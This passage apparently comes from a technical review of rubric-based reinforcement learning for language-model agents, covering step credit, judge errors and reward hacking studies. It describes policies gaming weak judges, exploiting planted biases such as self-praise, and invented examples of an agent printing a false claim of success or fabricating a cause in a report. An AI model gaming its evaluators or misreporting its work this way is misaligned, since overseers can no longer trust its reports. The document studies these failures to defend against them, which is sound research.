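The main experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which an agent writes code to carry out requests such as following certain artists on Spotify. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and never used AppWorld's unit tests as a reward except in one comparison run. They compared rubrics that the judge wrote afresh for each group (dynamic) with a fixed list of 21 general criteria (static), each with and without step credit. In the last row of the table, the policy judged its own attempts. The figures are percentages of tasks completed according to the unit tests, and "all three" means that the agent succeeded in each of three runs:

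| Training | Normal tasks | Normal, all three | Challenge tasks | Challenge, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 31.7 |
| Outcome reward from unit tests | 80.0 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 40.4 |
| Static rubric | 81.1 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 45.6 |
| Static rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 41.9 |
| Dynamic rubric | 82.1 | 66.3 | 59.3 | 42.5 |
| Dynamic rubric, step credit | 85.3 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 43.9 |
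| Same, policy as judge | 81.1 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 36.9 |

On the normal tasks, the full method beat the outcome reward by 5.3 points without access to any test results. Adding step credit raised the score by 3.2 points with a dynamic rubric but only 0.8 with a static one. Differences of about a point mean little, because most scores varied by around two points between checkpoints of the same run, and the researchers did not repeat the training to measure variation between runs. Part of every gain may also have little to do with what the reward measured, since training on random rewards raised the score to 74.0%.

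Step credit did not help everywhere. On the challenge tasks, which involve apps absent from training, it lowered the static rubric's "all three" score by 3.7 points. The plain static rubric, the simplest of the rubric methods, had the best "all three" score on these tasks. The full method had the highest average challenge success, but by only 1 point. On a banking test from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that the agents had not trained on, step credit took the static rubric from 19.4% to 18.7% and the dynamic one from 19.7% to 20.4%. Each change is smaller than one of the test's 97 tasks. The evidence for step credit in this work therefore comes mostly from new tasks that resemble the training tasks.

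The full method, which doesn't use test results, also raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 35.7% to 62.9% on the normal tasks. SALT, an earlier step-credit method that needs the outcome reward, had reached 66.2% with the same model.

The static rubric left little variation in scores for step credit to use, because within about 25 of the 100 training updates the agents were passing around 95% of its criteria, and they stayed at that level. The average pass rate on the dynamic criteria was 74.2% with step credit and 66.9% without it. These rates are lower than the static ones, but that doesn't mean the work was worse, because the judge was looking for criteria that some attempts would fail. When the researchers rescored the full method's trajectories on the static list, the trajectories passed 91.3% of the criteria.

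Step credit can differ between steps only if an attempt has both passes and failures. If the judge passes everything, every cited step has a quality of 1. With the static rubric, the share of attempts without both rose from 23.6% in the first ten updates to 91.9% in the last quarter of training. With dynamic rubrics it rose from 29.7% to 56.5%, so even in the full method, step credit gave no information about which steps were better for more than half of the attempts in that last quarter.

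*DRACO* says the update in these cases is exactly that of plain GRPO, but its formula gives a different update when an attempt has a positive advantage and only passes. The weights are then equal, so each step gets the same total, whatever its length. Tokens in the example's three steps would get 1.67, 0.56 and 1.67 respectively, whereas plain GRPO would give every token 1. The static run with step credit therefore favoured the text of short steps for much of its training, for a reason unrelated to the rubric. This might help explain the loss on the challenge tasks, although nobody has tested it.

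### An agent that repeats itself

Suppose an agent checks for duplicates, finds none left, and runs the same check three more times. The method above does not automatically discount the repeats. If the judge passes the criterion and cites all four checks, each gets full weight, which leaves less credit for the other steps. The judge could instead write a criterion against redundant work, and it did write some criteria about stopping once the task was complete. Two other designs use the reward formula to reduce what an agent gains from repetition.

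In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward changes in the environment and record which conditions the agent has already met. They were concerned with early training, when successes are rare. In a sample of attempts by the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 96.5% failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts, such as a command that worked or measurable progress on the task.

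Before training, a language model writes a rubric of 15 yes-or-no tests for each benchmark. Five detect new evidence, such as the location of an object the task needs. Five detect invalid actions, such as a command the environment rejects. Five detect when the agent does something the task requires, such as putting an object in the right place. Code fills in the details of each task and applies the tests after every action, so training needs no judge.

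Each action gets a mixture of two rewards:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r^{F} + \lambda\,r^{B}$$

The first term, $r^F$, adds up the evidence and execution tests that the action satisfies and subtracts a penalty for each sign of invalidity. It can reward the same condition repeatedly. The second term, $r^B$, rewards a condition only the first time it is met in the attempt. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the value used in the main experiments, an action that meets a new condition worth 0.1 receives 0.02 from the first term and 0.08 from the second. Meeting the same condition again receives 0.02, so five repeats add up to the same reward as meeting it for the first time, before any discounting of later rewards.

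The invalidity tests are a further defence because they cover repeated actions that have no effect. A loop in which every action does something, such as picking up an object and putting it down again, might get past them. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would end the reward for repeats altogether, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it, success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. That setting also removes the penalties for invalid actions, which appear only in the first term, so the drop doesn't show that rewarding repeats is useful.

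The algorithm credits each action with its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow it, including the reward for finishing the task. It then compares that sum with the sums for other actions taken in similar situations, and adds the result to the attempt's ordinary advantage. If no attempt in a group succeeds, the ordinary advantage is 0, so all the learning comes from the step rewards.

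With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success on ALFWorld to 92.0%, compared with 77.9% for plain GRPO. But GraphGPO, which derives step credit from successful attempts without a rubric, reached 91.7%. The ALFWorld result is therefore good evidence for dividing credit among steps, but weak evidence that a rubric is the best way to do it. The gap with GraphGPO was larger on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where success was 78.4%, against 75.5% for GraphGPO and 71.4% for GRPO. These figures are averages over three training runs.

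Tests like these work only when code can read the environment's state. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with research reports, where the relevance of a web page is a matter of judgment. The agent has separate tools for searching the web and reading pages. For each criterion in the report's rubric, the judge keeps a list of the supporting points found so far. When the agent reads a page, the judge compares it with each list and awards that criterion 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial new support or 0.5 for valuable new evidence. It then adds the new points to the list. The credit for a turn is the sum over all criteria, capped at 1.

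Suppose a report must explain why a factory closed and what happened to its workers. The first page gives a full account of the closure and scores 0.5. A second page with the same account scores 0, even if it is equally well written. A third adds one detail about the workers and scores 0.2. A judge without the lists might have given the second page 0.5 as well.

When the agent reads a page, the search turn that returned the page's address receives the credit the page earns. Search results that the agent never opens can also earn 0.1 for each criterion their previews support. Zhu and colleagues normalise these credits across all the research turns in a group and add them to the ordinary GRPO advantage, which comes mainly from the rubric score of the finished report. The turn that writes the report gets only the ordinary advantage.

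The full method averaged 61.7 on four research benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for plain GRPO starting from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. On three of the benchmarks, removing step credit lowered the average by 3.5 points. Keeping step credit but judging every page without the lists lowered it by 3.0 points, so most of the benefit came from recognising what was new. These results appear to rest on one training run per version, but the loss without the lists was at least 2 points on each of the three benchmarks.

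The researchers also rescored finished trajectories with and without the lists. They looked at pages that would have earned the top mark in isolation, on criteria for which the agent had already found some support. When the judge was given the list, 20.9% of those marks fell to zero for the agent trained with plain GRPO, compared with 12.0% for the agent trained with the lists, as one would expect if the second agent had learned to avoid redundant pages. The trajectories of the agent trained with the lists also became shorter during training, from an average of 13.2 turns to 7.8, even though 5% of the reward for the finished report depended on making enough tool calls.

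Because the judge scores previews without consulting the lists, an agent could perhaps earn the 0.1s again by repeating a search in slightly different words and leaving the results unopened. The falling number of turns suggests that this wasn't a common strategy, and adding preview credit raised the average score from 60.4 to 61.7. Repeated searches could matter more over a longer training run, or for an agent allowed more turns.

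The two designs differ in whether a step gets some of the credit for what comes later. Zhang and colleagues add later rewards to every action's credit. When Zhu and colleagues passed discounted credit back to earlier turns, their average fell from 61.7 to 59.9. Their method already credits each search for the pages it led to, so the discounted credit may mostly have rewarded turns that happened to come before a good one.

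### An agent that narrates progress

Attempt F claimed to have removed the duplicates but never did. Dividing the credit can make that mistake worse. Suppose F made its claim in a separate short step, by running a line of code that only prints "duplicates removed". Its four steps are loading the rows (150 tokens), writing an incomplete report with the wrong rate (200), saving the file (100) and printing the claim (50).

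All six attempts loaded the rows, so *DRACO*'s procedure would drop that criterion and the loading step would have no citation. The judge traces the two failures to the report, the pass on format to the saved file, and the mistaken pass on duplicates to the printed line. The resulting qualities are 0.67, 0, 1 and 1. F's advantage is still +1.22, but each token of the false claim gets +4.59, nearly four times what it would get under plain GRPO. In total, the false claim gets as much as the step that saved the file.

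If the judge had rejected the claim, step credit would have helped. F would have had an advantage of +0.24, so plain GRPO would have slightly reinforced the false line along with the rest of F. The step formula would have given that line a quality of 0 and no reinforcement. Dividing the credit therefore makes the judge's verdict matter more, whether the judge accepts or rejects a claim. It concentrates the reward on whatever convinced the judge, which can be a script or just a sentence.

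The judge in *DRACO* reads the whole trajectory, including what the environment returned, so it could notice that no script deleted an order. But it reads everything as one text, with labels for who produced each part. Text that the agent prints comes back under the environment's label, so the judge could mistake the agent's claim for a result.

The self-judging experiment gives a rough idea of how often a weaker judge would be too generous. The researchers sent the judging requests from a training run to the policy as it stood at each point, then compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's. The two agreed on 89.4% of verdicts. The policy passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. Its rate of generous verdicts rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. The comparison measures agreement with GPT-5.4, not accuracy,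 and it used a single quick verdict per criterion. In the training run in the table, the policy reasoned first and had to pass a criterion three times out of three. That run cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316 and matched the outcome reward on normal tasks.

*DRACO* argues that wrongly passing a criterion is the safer error because it narrows the gaps between attempts without changing their order. That holds if the judge is equally generous to every attempt, but only attempt F made the claim, so it ties with E.

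Giving credit for what the environment returns is a much stronger defence against overclaiming. In Zhang and colleagues' design, code checks the state before and after each action, so an agent that writes "I have now put the egg in the microwave" gets no credit unless the egg is there. In Zhu and colleagues' design, the judge scores the content of the pages and not the agent's commentary, so an agent gets no step credit for announcing that it has found strong evidence. However, when the agent opens a page, it states what it is looking for, and a model uses that goal to extract the relevant passages. A leading goal could influence the extract, although the paper reports no case of this. The agent could also gain credit by overclaiming in the finished report, because a judge scores the report as a whole and every turn shares in the result.

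### Judging the process without dividing the credit

A rubric can also discourage wasted steps without dividing the score among them. *SWE-TRACE* describes its rubric as feedback on a coding agent's intermediate steps, but the reward is a single score for the completed trajectory. A model writes a rubric for each software issue, covering which files the agent should look at, what kind of edit it should make, whether it keeps running useless checks, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. A second model, trained on pairs of better and worse trajectories, gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The reward is $(1-\gamma)s$ if the tests fail and $\gamma + (1-\gamma)s$ if they pass, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, failed attempts score at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7.

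Models trained with the rubric resolved more issues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, than models trained on test results alone. The share resolved rose from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one, a gain of about a dozen issues each. With the rubric, both models also used around 10% fewer tokens per issue. So an agent can learn to waste fewer steps without being told which steps were wasteful, as long as the wasteful attempts score lower overall.

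Under this rubric, an agent should lose points for repeating ineffective tests, but it might gain points for describing progress, because the scoring model reads the agent's messages along with the tool outputs. A failed attempt still can't outrank a successful one, but if every attempt in a group fails, the most persuasive one could get the largest advantage.

Another option is to use judgments of unfinished work only to allocate computation, not as part of the reward. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start four attempts at a task and pause them at regular intervals so a scorer can rate each one. The highest-rated attempts split into two continuations, those in the middle continue unchanged, and those far below the median stop. When all the branches have ended, GRPO trains on them using only the task's outcome reward.

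Splitting attempts in this way gives some credit to individual steps without needing a judge. Suppose two continuations share their first 13 steps, and one succeeds while the other fails. The shared steps get a positive advantage in one trajectory and a negative advantage in the other, so their updates tend to cancel. The remaining update applies mainly to the steps where the continuations differ.

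In their appendix, Li and colleagues remark that a language-model judge can give overly optimistic scores to trajectories that are repetitive or have little grounding in evidence, but they give no figures for how often this happens. To counter it, they combine the judge's score with a simple program that deducts points for repeating actions, making edits before looking at any evidence, and finishing too soon. A separate rule stops any branch that repeats the same action six times. Their judge was a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and a stronger one might be less prone to inflated scores.

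On SWE-bench Verified, plain GRPO resolved 22.2% of issues, random branching resolved 24.8%, and branching guided by the judge resolved 26.0%. A pretrained process reward model, which rates individual steps, did slightly better than the judge at 27.2%, although Li and colleagues warn that it may favour longer responses. More than half of the judge's improvement over GRPO therefore came from branching itself, and the judge's guidance resolved six more issues out of 500 than random branching did. An agent that described its progress convincingly could get extra continuations and waste some computation, but the claim would earn no reward unless one of those continuations passed the tests.

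## Errors by the judge that training amplifies

The judge that accepted attempt F's claim about the duplicates erred in the agent's favour. Judge error here means marking a criterion as met when better judges would reject it. Human experts would be the ideal standard, but they are too slow to grade every stage of a training run, so researchers often use stronger models instead.

When a judge gives text undeserved credit, training reinforces that text, so the judge makes the same error more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out that this applies to systematic errors. Random errors mostly cancel out over many attempts because they aren't tied to any particular behaviour. But if a certain phrase or shortcut reliably earns undeserved credit, the policy can learn to repeat it.

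### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth in written answers to medical and science questions, which the model answered without tools or files. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO, and its reward was a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts on the rubric's criteria. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained model's answers on the same criteria but never supplied rewards.

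The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts when grading the untrained policy's answers. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields. False positives made up 10.3% of the weak judge's medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the strong judge. These shares understate how often a judge accepts an unmet criterion, because they also count verdicts on criteria that were met. If 70% of the science criteria were unmet, as the panel's grading of the untrained policy roughly suggests, the weak judge would have accepted about 28% of the unmet ones.

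To see what training was teaching, the researchers graded answers to 300 test questions per field every 25 training steps. They looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepts now but rejected 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

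Suppose the judge newly credits eight criteria of equal weight. The panel members all accept four, all reject three, and disagree about one. The exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The disputed criterion doesn't count as an error, and neither does any criterion that the judge had already credited wrongly 25 steps earlier.

| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
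| Medicine | Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel rejected most of the newly credited criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

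Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. (The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its printed scores give 19%.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316, so the final improvement with the weak judge was about 60% as large.

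The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by experts, the panel's unanimous rejections and the strong judge's verdicts matched the experts about equally well, with macro-F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally) of around 80 out of 100. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because split votes don't count, but they are assuming that the unanimous rejections are right. The rise under the weak judge is firmer evidence because HealthBench scores fell during the same period, but each setting had only one training run.

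### Three kinds of error

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The shares below come from the medical and science answers. The agent examples are invented, based on the shop report.

| Kind of error | Share | What the judge does | Illustration for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
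| Partial compound | 36.0% | accepts a criterion with several parts when only some are met | The agent must remove duplicates and record how many it removed. It removes them but records nothing. |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | credits something the answer never states, or a claim without its required explanation | The report must state which week it covers. It gives no dates, and the judge infers the week from the orders. |
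| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | accepts a related idea or a match on the general topic | The report must give the share of orders fulfilled. It gives the share of orders paid for. |

The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was accepting a criterion when one required part was present but another was missing. The judges already had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it failed, so repeating the instruction would probably not help much. Splitting such criteria into separate items might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

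The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to trigger more of the errors the judge already made, rather than new kinds.

Judges make similar errors on agent trajectories. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined phone-agent attempts that at least four of five judging methods misjudged. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, there were 78 such attempts, and 71 of them were failures judged as successes. The most common causes, with 27 cases each, were accepting a partly completed task and missing a constraint, such as a request for the "nearest" car park. In another 17 cases, the screen only looked like a success.

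### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Under a weak judge, the training reward gives no warning that the policy has stopped improving. Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy itself. Their self-internalization gap compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. Put a question's rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers.
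2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it.
3. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the result over 300 questions.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.2. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

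Answers written with the rubric make a useful target because they are much better. The panel scored the untrained policy 0.75 on medical questions when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The rubric-guided answers also kept their quality throughout the weak-judge runs, so the gap didn't close merely because the target got worse.

The gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four runs. High correlations are unsurprising when both measures rise early in training, so the timing of the peak is a better test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising until about the end. In the weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak gave up at most 0.13% of the panel's reward. Stopping at the training judge's peak gave up more, between 0.45% and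 1.81%, but stopping late still lost little in these runs.

Agents could be a harder case. A medical criterion often contains the fact that the answer needs, so a policy that sees the rubric can copy it. For an agent task, a criterion such as "the completion rate matches the records" doesn't reveal the rate, so an agent that sees it still has to calculate the rate and may get it wrong.

### Which errors training finds first

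Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, an ordinary judge gives each answer a rubric score. A second judge adds 0.5 whenever it detects a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The score without the bonus is used to measure quality.

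The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on single written answers with each of the four biases, using HealthBench and VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The exceptions were the blessings bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench, and the researchers suspect that blessings and the format were too rare in those cases for the policy to discover in time.

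How soon exploitation began depended on whether the feature already tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this tendency in the first 60 training steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
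|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, a lower ratio went with a later start, probably because early training reinforces everything in a good answer, including features unrelated to its quality. Six runs are not many, but the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1. If it holds for agents, a judge that takes final messages at face value could be a problem early in training. Successful attempts usually end with a statement that the work is done, so training would reinforce that statement along with the work.

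Once the policy had discovered a bias, it exploited that bias faster when the feature was easier to produce. In five of the runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the bonuses for words and for blessings still raised it slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

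The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where exploitation began, without access to the score that excludes the bonus. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, missed three of the six cases. Real training would be a harder test, since each of these runs had a single planted bias that added the same bonus every time.

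### How often judges misread trajectories

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model judges against expert labels for 1,302 web-agent trajectories. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories each judge called successful were failures. The benchmarks' own programmatic checks had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the real successes.

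Expert labels can also be disputed. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, re-examined 30 of the attempts the experts had labelled successful and considered eight to be failures. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as success, for example whether an unrequested side effect makes an attempt a failure.

Judges have improved since then. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone-agent trajectories, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best result came from a simple method that gave Gemini 3 Flash up to 48 screenshots from across the attempt. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

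A single accuracy figure can hide what a judge cannot detect. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and inserted one fault into each copy. Some faults left the final reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

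The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one, flagging all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it often missed invented promises in the reply. Of the four promises that Mohammadi inserted, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. A judge can therefore be reliable on one kind of criterion and nearly useless on another. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges were especially weak at telling false claims of success from real successes, with none scoring above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

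### What judge errors cost an agent in training

Wang, Gu and colleagues also ran a controlled training experiment on agents. They trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model that operates phone apps, with GRPO on the easy tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark. Only the source of the reward changed. Three runs used a language-model judge, and the fourth used the benchmark's programmatic check. The table gives each source's agreement with human labels and the trained agent's best success rate, averaged over three seeds:

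| Source of reward | Agreement with humans | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The programmatic check agreed with humans only 2.4 percentage points more often than the best judge did, yet the agent trained on it succeeded 9.2 points more often on easy tasks. Part of that lead may arise because the same check also graded the final test, so an agent trained on it could learn the check's quirks as well as the tasks. This overlap doesn't affect the comparison among the three judges.

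GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different errors. When GPT-5.2 marked an attempt successful, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which suggests that crediting failed attempts does more harm than rejecting successful ones. The researchers treat this as only suggestive because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the final checkpoint. All four rewards were for whole tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm errors on individual criteria would do.

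### Stronger judges and better evidence

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the exploitation rate with a strong judge stayed below half the level it reached with the weak judge. But a stronger judge costs more to run, and it can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. Judges without a rubric mostly preferred the original model's medical answers, even to those of the model trained with the strong judge.

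For trajectories, switching to a stronger model can replace one kind of error with another. Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, tested two existing judges of web agents with their original models and with GPT-5.2, alongside their own Universal Verifier. The verifier writes a rubric from the task alone. It then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and trusts them over the agent's claims. Below, a false positive is a failed attempt that the judge called successful, and a false negative is the reverse. Each cell gives the rate on the team's own 140 trajectories, then on 106 that outside annotators labelled:

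| Judge | Model | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

GPT-5.2 reduced the older judges' false positives but made them reject more real successes. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false positives but still rejected nearly a third of the successes. The outside set is the better test because the team developed the verifier on its own set.

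These figures concern whether the whole task succeeded. The verifier also produces a progress score. To compare it with human scores, Rosset and colleagues counted 0.8 or more as a pass. The false-positive rate was 4% on their own set and 20% on the outside one. So a judge that rarely passes a failed task may still give false credit for partial progress fairly often. On these scores, the human annotators didn't agree with one another much more than the verifier agreed with them.

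Another option is to give the judge evidence beyond the screenshots. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that inspects the files and databases an agent leaves behind and doesn't accept the agent's completion message as sufficient evidence for any requirement. Compared with a judge that used the same model but only saw recorded observations, it reduced false positives from 15.4% to 7.7% on AndroidWorld and from 27.9% to 13.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Some of the reduction comes from attempts on which the verifier reached no verdict, which the researchers counted as rejections. These made up about 18% of the AndroidWorld attempts and 22% of the OSWorld ones.

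### Trained judges and scoring tools

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a trained judge and code to score single answers to questions about images. Several frontier models scored sample answers, and the researchers used the consensus to train a smaller judge. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, and the share of answers on which it got every criterion right rose from 51.9% to 87.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the consensus labels produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy on individual criteria to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning added the rest. Some of the improvement was in following the required procedure, such as choosing the right tool. Accuracy was also measured against the consensus of other models, so the judge could have learned their shared mistakes.

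Scoring tools can check some criteria in place of the judge. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to give the time as 14:30, a language model extracts the time from the answer, and code compares it with 14:30. The model isn't given the correct time or the image, so it can't use them to fill in a time that the answer leaves out. This method could check about 61% of the criteria, and the judge handled the rest.

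The researchers tested these measures on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The table gives the share of criteria wrongly credited:

| Type of bad answer | Full method | Without the code check | With correct values and images visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

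The code check removed between 15% and 24% of the false credits, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary answers. Hiding the correct values and images helped by a similar amount. Policies trained with the full method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks after training on three different datasets, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for policies rewarded only for the final answer. These gains of about one to two points come from the whole method, including the rubric, so they don't show how much the code check contributed.

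The extraction step remains a weak point because comparing values exactly doesn't help if the model extracts one that the answer never gave. On answers written to fool the judge, the method gave false credit on 21.4% of the criteria it checked with code and 13.7% of those it left to the judge. The two groups contain different criteria, so these rates don't show that code checks are worse. Some agent tasks don't need extraction because code can inspect the environment directly, as in Zhang and colleagues' method. In the shop task, code could count the loaded rows and look for repeated order numbers.

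## Rubrics that leave faults unpunished

A policy can also earn false gains when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose an attempt at the shop report meets all five criteria, but the agent removed the duplicates by overwriting the shop's original records and, in the report, blamed a fall in orders on a courier strike it made up. Even a better judge would score this attempt 1, because no criterion covers the original records or the reasons for a change in sales.

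Four of the shop's criteria are presence criteria, which the agent meets by including something. Only one, that no order may appear twice, is an absence criterion, which the agent meets by avoiding a fault. Rubrics tend to be lopsided like this because someone who knows the task, or has a good answer to work from, can list what a report needs, but nobody can list every way it could mislead. A policy may also pick up new ways during training. A broad criterion such as "the report contains no false statements" covers many faults at once, but it is hard to apply because the judge has to check every statement. For a presence criterion, the judge usually only has to find one.

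### Judging the same answers without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate this problem from judge error. They had their panel of three frontier models compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge. This policy writes single answers and uses no tools. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both comparisons produced a winner on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it, while the reverse happened on only 8.

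Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rating instructions told the panel to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model, whose answers were about a third as long. Different instructions might have produced a smaller drop.

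To see what the reward had been paying for, the researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The table shows how often answers met each type before and after training:

| What the criterion checks | Kind | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
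| A specific statement | presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and format | presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No forbidden content | absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
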